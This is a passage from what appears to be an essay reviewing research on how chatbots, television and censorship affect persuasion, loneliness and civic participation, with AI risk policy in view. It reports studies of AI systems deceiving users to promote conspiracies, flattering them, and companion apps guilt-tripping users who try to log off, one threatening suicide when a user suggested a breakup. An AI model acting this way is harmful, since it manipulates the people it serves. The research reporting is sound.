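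Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single conversation in which the chatbot argued its case openly moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, more than ten times as much.

This experiment is some of the best evidence about chatbots in ordinary life, and it suggests that heavy use doesn't automatically give a chatbot much influence over its users' politics. People can keep using a chatbot for two months and rarely discuss a particular policy with it. But the experiment tested whether a chatbot could change an opinion, not whether using one made people more or less politically active. The critics mainly fear that people will keep their opinions but stop acting on them, and this experiment would not detect that.

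Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects seen in studies have not appeared in the real world. Simon (2026) also thinks it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into influence, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. The petition experiments paid people to listen, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle outside a survey may be getting people to engage at all. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, some campaigns have started trying, using AI text messages in the 2026 US midterms to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

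Companies with popular chatbots already have people's attention, which most campaigns lack. The covert experiment suggests they would gain little by slipping political arguments into everyday conversations, but they might gain much more by openly asking users, particularly those who already agree with them, to discuss a bill and sign a petition.

### Who decides what the chatbot argues for

These abilities could strengthen or weaken a society's response to AI risk, depending on who instructs the model. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each discussed with an AI model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model had instructions to argue either for the theory or against it, and permission to lie. It could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the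 conspiracy rated the model as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than people who heard the case against it.

Corrections afterward reversed the effect, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. But the company that runs a chatbot decides whether to keep such safeguards, and accuracy alone doesn't prevent one-sided persuasion. A model could argue against an AI safety law using only true statements about the law's costs, without mentioning the danger it was meant to reduce.

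## Comfort, distraction and pressure on governments

Postman took from Huxley the idea that amused people stop making demands on those in power. The experiments on Facebook and chatbots compared people's knowledge, opinions and political acts, but they could not show whether contentment made anyone ask less of a government. The closest test comes from East Germany in the 1980s, where most people, but not all, could watch television from richer, freer West Germany.

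### Western television in East Germany

Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found that West German television made young East German viewers more supportive of the communist regime. During the Cold War, Western governments paid for broadcasts to communist countries because they believed uncensored news would turn people against their rulers. East Germany seemed an ideal place for this to work, since West German television was in the viewers' own language and covered East German politics, and by the 1980s 85 to 90% of East Germans watched it regularly.

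Their comparison depends on geography. Distance and terrain cut off most of the Dresden district, in the southeast, from Western transmitters. In a survey of 3,564 people, 64% of those in the Dresden district said they never watched West German television. In seven other districts, only 2% said they never watched it, and 65% said they watched every day.

A state institute for youth research carried out the survey between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. Most respondents were teenagers or young adults. People in a dictatorship have reasons to lie to a pollster, so the institute handed out unmarked questionnaires to whole groups and collected them in a sealed urn. A third of respondents disagreed that East Germany's rulers used their power in line with the respondent's own views, which suggests that many were willing to criticize the regime.

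Viewers and non-viewers had almost the same opinion of the regime. But dissatisfied people may have been keener to watch Western television, which would hide any calming effect. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared places rather than viewers:

effect of watching = (S₁ − S₀) / (V₁ − V₀)

S₁ is average support for the regime in the districts with reception, and S₀ is average support in Dresden. V₁ and V₀ are the shares of people in those two regions who watched West German television. About 62% of respondents would watch with reception but not without it. If support were 0.13 points higher in the districts with reception, watching would have raised those people's support by 0.13 / 0.62, or about 0.21 points.

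Kern and Hainmueller estimated that Western television raised agreement with three statements about belief in Marxism-Leninism, attachment to East Germany and agreement with how the regime used its power. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and parents' occupations, the increases were 0.19 to 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 4. These effects are roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, larger than most in the social media trials.

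Kern and Hainmueller conclude that the programs made life under the East German regime more bearable, and so made the regime easier to tolerate. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, and people there watched television mainly for entertainment. Viewers were 0.40 points more satisfied, on a five-point scale, with what they could do in their free time. Another possible explanation is that reports on crime and unemployment put viewers off the West. Viewers felt about 0.17 points less attached to West Germany, also on a five-point scale, but that difference could be due to chance.

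Exit visa applications fit this explanation. People who applied could lose their jobs, so an application is a more serious sign of discontent than a survey answer. Within the Dresden district, counties without a television signal averaged 6.0 new applications a year per 1,000 residents from 1985 to 1988, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least partial reception. This comparison covers only 16 counties, though. East Berlin had good reception but also the second-highest application rate of the eight districts in 1988, so television was clearly not the only influence.

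The regime came to believe that Western television helped it. In the 1960s, party youth squads had torn down hundreds of antennas that pointed west. In the 1980s, residents of Weissenberg illegally installed a satellite dish, and local officials pleaded with the state to let them keep it. The officials reported that residents had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications for exit visas. In August 1988 the Politburo, the party's top committee, lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes.

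However, people with poor reception knew what they were missing, and they complained to the authorities. In the town of Marienberg, an order to remove a dish that served 4,000 households led to mass protests. Part of the gap in support may therefore come from resentment in Dresden rather than contentment elsewhere. If so, the survey is better evidence of how people react to lacking a pleasure that others have than of how a whole country reacts to getting a new one.

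Kern and Hainmueller could rule out some other explanations. Dresden resembled the other districts in income, housing and many other respects, and it had voted much as they did in 1946, before television. A 1984 survey produced similar results, as did a comparison with Greifswald, a northeastern town that also had poor reception. But people in Greifswald would have felt left out too, so that comparison doesn't rule out feeling left out as an explanation.

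### Contentment and protest

In autumn 1989, mass protests helped end communist rule in East Germany. Western television could have made protests less common where reception was good, by pacifying viewers, or more common, by showing them on the news that others were protesting. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern (2015), in *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television on protest*, found no effect in either direction.

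They collected 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990 from police reports, secret police records and published histories. They estimated the television signal in each county from the terrain and the position of the Western transmitters, and adjusted for more than 20 other differences between counties. They explain in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015) that the result held when they let the effect differ before and after the Wall fell, and when they looked only at each county's first protest. Kern had reached the same conclusion in an earlier study, summarized in The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011).

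The simplest interpretation is that a moderate difference in attitudes did not affect whether people protested. Granovetter's model could explain this, since someone slightly more content than a neighbor will still join a protest once it is large enough to exceed most people's thresholds. Alternatively, the entertainment may have discouraged protest by comforting people about as much as the news encouraged it. In that case, a companion chatbot, which comforts people without bringing them news, might reduce protest even though West German television did not.

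When East Germans revolted in June 1953, observers on both sides of the Iron Curtain credited Western radio, especially a station in the American sector of Berlin, with spreading the revolt. In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff compared places where the station's signal was stronger and weaker, and found no evidence that its broadcasts had this effect. They think social ties probably spread the revolt. If they are right, a chatbot that causes people to lose friends would do more political damage than one that only makes them content.

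### Access without demand

People can fail to notice a danger because they have no way to read about it or because they don't look. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, separated these causes in an experiment with about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. China's government blocks many foreign news sites, but when the experiment began in 2015, software that gets around the blocks was cheap and the authorities mostly left its users alone.

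Chen and Yang set aside 331 students who already had such software and randomly gave two-thirds of the others free access to it for 18 months. For four months, they also encouraged some of these students to read foreign news. In the first two months, newsletters told the students about blocked sites. In the next two, the students could earn $2.50 on each of four quizzes by giving correct answers, which were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the New York Times.

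Students who got free access without encouragement spent virtually no time on blocked news sites, and only 55% of them activated the software. By comparison, 86% of students who won a free account with a video streaming service activated it. The newsletters also had little effect, so unfamiliarity with the sites was not the main obstacle. Fear probably wasn't either, since a few dollars would hardly persuade a frightened person to take the risk.

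The quizzes did change what students read, and the change lasted more than a year after the payments stopped. Encouraged students spent about 3.4 minutes a week longer on the New York Times than students with access alone. That isn't much, but they read more when there was more censored news. Around the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, which Chinese media hardly mentioned, they averaged 9 minutes, while the others averaged about 2, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019). When the free access ended, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated how much they could learn from foreign news, though the students may also have formed a habit.

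By the end, students encouraged to read foreign news rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, and they talked about politics more. But they were no more likely to say they had joined a protest or voted in local elections. The share who planned to apply to graduate schools abroad rose by 13.5 percentage points, from 21%.

In most democracies, anyone with an internet connection can read about AI risk for free, so by analogy publishing more information may do little by itself. Yang concluded in an interview with the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look", but the newsletters had already done that, and students began to look only when the quizzes offered them up to $10 each.

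The students' knowledge spread slowly. If a student who read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang calculated that this effect was too small for the few students who already had access to inform the rest. But if every student got both access and encouragement, by their estimate, enough would read foreign news to inform the whole student population. A campaign about AI risk may likewise reach few people beyond its own audience until that audience is large.

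### Blocked entertainment and deliberate distraction

People sometimes come across political news while looking for entertainment. In one case that Chen and Yang mention, China suddenly blocked Instagram on September 29, 2014, a few days after protests began in Hong Kong. The number of people posting each day with a location tag in mainland China fell by only about half. Many of those who kept posting got around the block with new software. One such program, VPN Express, rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China.

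The software also gave users access to sites that China had blocked for years. New Twitter accounts in China rose to about six times their usual number. Nearly 80% of the accounts that the newcomers first followed belonged to people in entertainment, the arts or sports. But by the second day, the newcomers were discussing Hong Kong's politics about as often as established users were. Readers also visited blocked Wikipedia pages in large numbers, including those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

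Some of the effect lasted. About six times as many people joined Twitter in the week after the block as in an ordinary week. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, the number of them who discussed his death was about three times what one would expect from an ordinary week's new users. Each newcomer was therefore roughly half as likely as a typical new user to discuss it, but the political audience still grew.

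Here attachment to an entertaining product made people act, and they learned about politics by accident. But this happened because the government had blocked entertainment and forbidden news with the same firewall. An American who loses a favorite chatbot can switch to another without coming across new information. A crisis may be a closer parallel. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, found that people who followed the news closely during the pandemic also came across sensitive information unrelated to the virus. A serious AI accident might similarly lead people to read about other AI risks.

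China's government also distracts people on purpose. The estimate of 448 million posts a year that Williams cites comes from the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who found that these posts rarely argue with critics. Most praise the country or its revolutionary history, and they tend to come in bursts when people might organize. Earlier work by the same researchers showed that censors prioritize removing posts about collective action.

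Officials apparently think changing the subject is safer than trying to win the argument. King, Pan and Roberts studied what the government posted, not what readers did afterwards, so their study doesn't prove the tactic works. The posts also appear when public attention is most dangerous to the government, whereas a company running a feed wants people's attention every day.

### Disasters that compete with the Olympics

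In May 1999, a storm killed 278 people in India on the day that a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the US gave its victims no disaster relief. A year earlier, when there was less competing news, a similar storm had killed 250 people in India. The networks covered that storm, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which made the victims eligible for relief.

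Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether this was a pattern, using 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. Severe disasters attract both news coverage and aid, so comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would be misleading. They instead looked for things that push disasters off the news but are unrelated to the victims' needs.

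One measure was the Olympic Games, and the other was news pressure, the number of minutes an evening broadcast gives to its top three segments, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. On the day in 1995 when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, those segments took up 16.5 minutes of a half-hour program. Neither measure was related to how many people the disasters killed or affected, as you would expect if the timing was accidental.

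About one in five disasters received relief. A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to get news coverage, and also 5 or 6 points less likely to get relief. To show how much this matters, Eisensee and Strömberg converted the effects into deaths. In simplified form, their model was:

chance of relief = 0.0442 × ln(number killed) − 0.0078 × news pressure + other factors

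A disaster at the busiest time for news had to kill about six times as many people as one at the quietest time to have the same chance of relief. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many as one on an ordinary day. The first figure comes from the range of news pressure, which ran from 4.42 to 14.19 minutes. That difference of 9.77 minutes lowers the chance of relief by 0.0078 × 9.77, or about 0.076 (7.6 percentage points). To make up for that, the number killed has to be larger by a factor of e^(0.076 / 0.0442), or about 5.6.

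The figure of six compares the two extremes, and most disasters fell between them. Coverage also made no difference to many disasters, because they were either severe enough to get relief anyway or too minor to get it at all. Eisensee and Strömberg think coverage raised the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points on average. For borderline disasters, which made the news only when little else was happening, they estimate an increase of around 70 points, with a wide margin of error.

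This is good evidence that distraction can change what a democratic government does, but weaker evidence that engagement-maximizing technology has this effect. The disasters lost their place in a broadcast of fixed length, which can happen without anyone being addicted to a product. Eisensee and Strömberg also could not tell why coverage mattered. Citizens who saw the news may have lobbied for aid, or officials may have wanted good publicity or assumed that voters cared about whatever was on television. In either of those last two cases, officials might neglect AI risk because it was missing from the news, even if the public was worried about it.

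Slow disasters got much less attention than sudden ones. The networks covered about 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but under 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a food shortage had to kill 38,920 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) analyzed 135 million articles from 123 countries since 2016 and found that foreign media still favor earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

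Victims of slow disasters sometimes got help anyway. In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, the US sent relief after 30% of droughts but only 21% of earthquakes. Droughts affected far more people on average, and officials evidently learned about them in other ways. A government can respond to a slow danger that rarely appears on television, as long as someone has the job of measuring it.

### From autocracies and disasters to AI

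East Germans and Chinese students could not vote their rulers out and took serious risks if they protested. Discontented people in a democracy can pressure their government much more easily, so a product that makes them more content might reduce that pressure more than Western television did in East Germany. On the other hand, even contented people can express their preferences in regular elections. Mediaset's light entertainment, for example, did not lower turnout in Italy.

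The theory that comfort weakens political demands fits harms that people feel in their own lives better than it fits catastrophic risks. Western television relieved boredom, which was part of what made life in East Germany unpleasant. Loss of control over AI isn't a daily discomfort, and enjoying their evenings more gives people no particular reason to fear it less. Someone who expects to lose a job to AI is more like the East German viewers, because the trouble is personal and a chatbot could offer some consolation.

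The neglect of slow disasters is a closer comparison for catastrophic risks. Loss of control of AI might build up gradually and out of sight, which would give television little to show until something went badly wrong. But without public attention, officials would find it harder to act on this danger than to send food to people in a drought that the networks had ignored. They can count the people who are short of food, but experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and there is no agreed measure of how close it has come.

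A distraction also does more harm when a government has to act quickly. Disaster victims need help within days, but legislators with a year to pass a bill can lose two weeks to the Olympics and still pass it. Losing two weeks just after an AI accident could matter a great deal if legislators are willing to act only while the story is in the news.

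## Chatbots and time spent with other people

Many people take part in politics only after someone asks them to, so an AI accident could hold the public's attention for two weeks and still bring few people to a meeting. In *Voice and Equality* (1995), a study of participation in the United States, the political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady gave three reasons why people stay out of politics: they can't take part, they don't want to, or nobody asked. People who had been asked were more active, and many requests came through workplaces, churches and associations that had little to do with politics.

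The same researchers later showed that recruiters approach people they expect to agree. This partly explains why being asked predicts participation, and it means that comparing people who were asked with people who weren't exaggerates the effect of asking. Still, a personal request requires two people to be in touch. If chatbots reduce contact between people, they could lower participation without changing anyone's opinion about AI.

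*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists something close to this among possible harms. It suggests that as people spend more of their social lives with AI, less of the influence on them will come from other people, including friends of friends whom they never meet. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, without data. A chatbot can also pass on a request, as the British petition trials showed, but only if someone instructs it to.

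### Two weeks without AI

The best evidence on contact with other people comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), an experiment with 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers paid 306 of them, chosen at random, to give up AI assistants for 14 days, and the other 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

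For 84% of these people, productivity was the most frequent use of AI, and a fifth said they had never used it socially. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

The researchers compared how much each group changed from its starting point:

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI, in standard deviations | Clearly different from zero? |
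|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social interactions per day, from daily surveys | +0.15 | Yes |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No, but close |
| Time spent socializing per day | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | No |

An effect of 0.18 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile for in-person contact. The abstract lists more time socializing among the significant effects, but the average difference in the table could be due to chance. There is clearer evidence that the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. People's mood and general well-being did not measurably change.

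After two weeks without AI, 42% of people said their social interactions had improved, and another 42% said little or nothing had changed. About one in 13 said they had turned to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Others said they had more free time or paid more attention during conversations. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the number of minutes they normally spent with AI each day made no difference.

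Two weeks after the experiment ended, the treatment group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the control group and reported using AI less. However, records from the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT data show no clear difference in use. The records are noisy, but the mismatch is a reason for caution about the loneliness and contact results, which were also self-reported. People paid to give up AI may also notice and report the benefits of doing so more readily than the drawbacks.

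The trial has other weaknesses. In the treatment group, where people stood to lose an $80 bonus, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, whose bonus was under $6. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar results, though no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers. They also chose the sample size to detect effects of 0.3 or more. When a study's estimated effects are much smaller than it was designed to detect, they tend to be overestimates, so the true effects may be smaller than those in the table.

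Giving up an assistant may also have different effects from never having had one. Someone who has relied on ChatGPT for two years may need a lot of help from colleagues in the first two weeks without it, and less once they have relearned to do the work alone. However, the gap in contact was still growing when the trial ended.

### What it would mean for a whole society

Despite these doubts, the result matters more for society's capacity to respond to AI risk than a similar finding about companion users would. The trial's participants most resemble the quarter of American adults who use a chatbot daily, while only 4% use one for companionship. So if practical use reduces contact with other people, it does so for roughly six times as many people as companionship use could.

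The trial may also understate the effect on a society, because a conversation involves two people. Suppose that, before AI, everyone starts five conversations a day and has another five that other people start, for a total of ten. Everyone then gets an assistant and starts one fewer conversation, so each person starts four and receives four, for a total of eight. If one person gives up AI, they start five again but still receive only four, for a total of nine. A trial would therefore measure a loss of one conversation a day per person, although AI had reduced each person's total by two.

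The general rule, if users start a share *d* fewer conversations and a share *u* of people are users, is:

average loss of contact = u × d

loss that a trial detects = d / 2

When everyone uses AI, *u* is 1 and the real loss is twice what the trial detects. This assumes that people start half of their conversations and don't replace the lost ones with other conversations. It also ignores that a colleague who is interrupted less may use the time to have lunch with a friend. Still, it is plausible that everyone's use and a person's own use have effects in the same direction, which wasn't clear for Facebook.

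However, the trial provides little evidence about engagement maximization. People would still ask a useful assistant instead of a colleague even if it answered every question in one short message and never invited another. This explanation fits the finding that daily minutes of use did not predict the effect. If usefulness explains the lost contact, a law against addictive design might not restore most of it.

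We also don't know whether the lost conversations were the kind that turn to politics, because Zhao and colleagues counted interactions but did not record what people discussed. A question about a spreadsheet can turn into a chat about tonight's school board meeting.

### Warmer and more flattering chatbots

Other trials come closer to testing engagement maximization, because they compare chatbots that differ in how they treat the user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made an AI model more or less eager to form a relationship. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity, *v*, that went with warm, personal behavior, and added a multiple of it:

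new activity = old activity + λv

At λ = 1 the model was very warm, claimed to have experiences of its own and showed interest in the user's life, while at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers could set λ to any value in between, much as a drug trial varies the dose.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked with one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same weeks, people became more attached. Users of the relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness at the end of conversations than users of the colder ones, and they were keener to seek AI companionship in future. At the end of the month, 44% of all participants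 chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot.

Some people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person would develop this pattern for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version rather than politics with a relationship-avoiding one. Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5. The typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level, at about 0.3.

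Yet Kirk and colleagues found no effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connectedness. The estimate favored the warmer versions by 0.04 standard deviations, and its margin of error rules out harm of more than about 0.02. This is strong evidence that a month of moderate use of a warm chatbot does not make most people lonelier than a month with a cold one. But both groups used AI, so the comparison would miss any harm common to both versions.

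Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of chatbot flattery in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their longest study, they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The flattery group rated their satisfaction with real-life interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, but spent just as much time with other people.

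A shorter experiment by the same team, with 592 people, comes close to testing whether a brief chatbot conversation could replace time with a friend. Each participant described a personal problem, discussed it with a flattering or a neutral chatbot, and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who used the flattering chatbot felt more strongly than those who used the neutral one that they had already talked the problem through enough, by 0.26 standard deviations. They also expected to need more effort to make the other person understand. The experiment measured feelings about a conversation that might never take place, and the three-week study suggests that such feelings don't quickly reduce time with others.

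People may choose the flattering product anyway. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 55% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company that trains on such preferences could repeat OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o.

### A month with ChatGPT

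People often cite a four-week trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI as evidence that chatbots make users lonely. In the trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

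People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, after allowing for how they had scored at the start. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so a breakup, for example, could have caused both the loneliness and the extra chatting. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly across the whole group. Because everyone used the chatbot, the researchers can't tell whether it contributed to either change, and they mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

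In the randomized comparisons, people with the expressive voice, the more engaging design, spent 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, against 4.4 minutes for people with text. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text, but these advantages faded at longer daily use. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than freely chosen ones did. Use was light throughout, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day.

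Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, use a further result from this trial to argue that people drift into relying on AI for emotional support. A worker asks for help with a tense email, mentions being upset and gets a kind reply, and next time goes to the chatbot first. At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI:

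| Topic of daily conversations | Preference for a person | Preference for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Freely chosen | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Impersonal | Little change | Little change |

The researchers assigned the topics at random, so this comparison is more reliable than the one between heavy and light users. But the trial measured stated preferences, not whom people actually confided in. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but still want regulators to cover general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps, and to stop companies from using emotional conversations to increase engagement.

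The result in the last row and that of the deactivation trial can both be true, even though mostly practical use seemed to reduce contact in the trial. People may ask a chatbot instead of a colleague about a formula and still prefer to tell a friend about a divorce. In that case, practical use would reduce their casual contact, while emotional use would slowly change whom they confide in. The loss of casual contact may matter more for recruitment, since a club secretary looking for volunteers usually asks many acquaintances, not just close friends.

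### People who already use companions

None of these trials studied people who had chosen a companion chatbot for themselves. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom donated their chats. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Surveys that ask about purpose may therefore miss many people who use a chatbot as a companion.

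People who used the chatbot mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, and people with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to use it that way. Among companionship users, those who disclosed more about themselves had lower well-being, whereas confiding in another person usually goes with greater closeness and well-being. The researchers found this link between disclosure and lower well-being when they defined companionship by people's stated main purpose, but not when they used people's descriptions of the relationship. More intensive use overall went with higher well-being, so the study doesn't support a general claim that chatbots make people unhappy.

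*AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), a Stanford summary for the public, says that some users felt lonelier after seeking support from chatbots. But participants answered the survey only once, and unhappy people may be more likely to want an AI companion.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people in person, by 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of involvement. These figures resemble those from the deactivation trial, but this study measured involvement and in-person time at the same time, so either could have come first. Almost two-thirds of the original participants had also dropped out.

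Loneliness and chatbot use may reinforce each other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on another year-long study, of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and doing so seemed to make them lonelier over time. This cycle could gradually draw people out of civic life, though it would start with those who already had few friends to recruit them into it.

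In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that a conversation with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a person, and better than watching videos. Their longest experiment lasted a week. A chatbot might relieve loneliness for an evening but increase it over a year, and no trial has followed the same people long enough to find out.

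Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on AI companions mixed. They cite studies that link heavy use to loneliness and less contact with people, others in which chatbots reduced loneliness, and others that found no measurable effect. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a report on a Stanford workshop co-organized with the AI company Anthropic, also leaves the overall effect open. It describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category" and suggests that companions should give people practice for human relationships.

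The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they addressed different questions. A single conversation with a chatbot can comfort a lonely person. Making a chatbot warmer or more flattering increases attachment or makes human company less satisfying, but hasn't reduced contact with other people within a month. Taking assistants away from regular users did increase that contact. Long-term users of companion chatbots see fewer people if they are more involved with their chatbots, but nobody has yet separated the possible reasons. The evidence that chatbots displace human contact is therefore stronger for ordinary assistants than for the products that critics worry about most.

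### Companions that discourage leaving

Companion apps supply the clearest examples of engagement maximization. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested six apps with simulated users. After four exchanges, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now". Two people read 1,200 of the chatbots' replies and sorted the manipulative ones by tactic. Some chatbots suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or implied that the user would hurt them by leaving. Others asked questions to get another answer, or ignored the goodbye.

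Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25, and read chat excerpts from most of them. The chatbots claimed to need the user's care, pushed for a more intense relationship and sometimes started sexual exchanges the user did not want. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up.

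A sample of sixteen people, recruited mostly through online communities, can show that these tactics exist but not how common they are. Neither study shows whether staying longer leads users to see fewer people. But the tactics work when a person has decided to do something else, such as leave for a meeting that starts in ten minutes. They also give users a reason to feel guilty about leaving, which television did not.

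### From less contact to less participation

None of the studies in this section reports whether people voted, volunteered or protested. The BallotBot experiment examined turnout, but it tested an election guide, not a companion chatbot. So there is some experimental evidence that chatbot use reduces contact with other people, but the claim that less contact lowers civic participation rests on analogy with older research.

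Spending more time with friends doesn't necessarily lead people to take part in politics more. People who left Facebook in the 2018 trial spent more time with friends and family, but people who left it before the 2020 election took part in politics less. Leaving Facebook also meant missing petitions and invitations. AI assistants deliver few of these, so if people gave up an assistant and spent more time with others, the benefit to political recruitment might be clearer.

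A rough calculation shows how much depends on which users are affected:

total fall in participation = share of adults affected × fall in participation among them

This illustration assumes that AI reduces users' contact with other people by 10%. That reduction would match the deactivation trial if the standard deviation of daily contacts were about two-thirds of the average. The illustration also assumes that half of all participation happens only because someone asks, and that requests fall in proportion to contact. Users would then participate 5% less. The last column doubles the result, assuming that each conversation a user doesn't start is also lost to someone else.

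| Who is affected | Share of US adults | Total fall, users only | Total fall, including people they would have talked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use chatbots for companionship | 4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| People who use them for emotional support | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Daily chatbot users | About 25% | About 1.3% | About 2.5% |
| All chatbot users | 49% | About 2.5% | About 4.9% |

A small effect on many people can reduce total participation more than a large effect on a few. If companionship users halved their participation, the total would fall by 2%, less than if all chatbot users cut theirs by 5%. The estimate also depends on how researchers count companionship users. Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of their British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. If companionship users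 cut their participation by 5%, the total would fall by about 1.7% using the first figure and 0.2% using the second.

A fall of 2.5% would mean one fewer person at a meeting of 40. If voting fell by the same proportion, turnout would drop from 60% to 58.5%, close to the drop in midterm turnout that Gentzkow estimated for a decade of television. But many people vote without being asked, so meeting attendance and volunteering would probably fall more than turnout.

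The 5% is the least certain number in the calculation, and the true effect could even be in the opposite direction. An assistant that drafts the minutes and the grant application might keep a tired volunteer from quitting, and that volunteer might recruit ten others. If this happens often enough, assistants would raise participation among their users, and wider use would make the gain larger.

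## Campaigns by attached users and by bereaved parents

Some people have become more active in politics because they loved a chatbot or because they blame one for their child's death. Users attached to GPT-4o fought OpenAI's decision to withdraw it, and at least a few of them campaigned against safety laws. Bereaved parents sued chatbot companies and asked legislators for such laws. One of the parents' best-known lawsuits is about GPT-4o, so the two groups were partly fighting over the same product.

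### How users won GPT-4o back and then lost it

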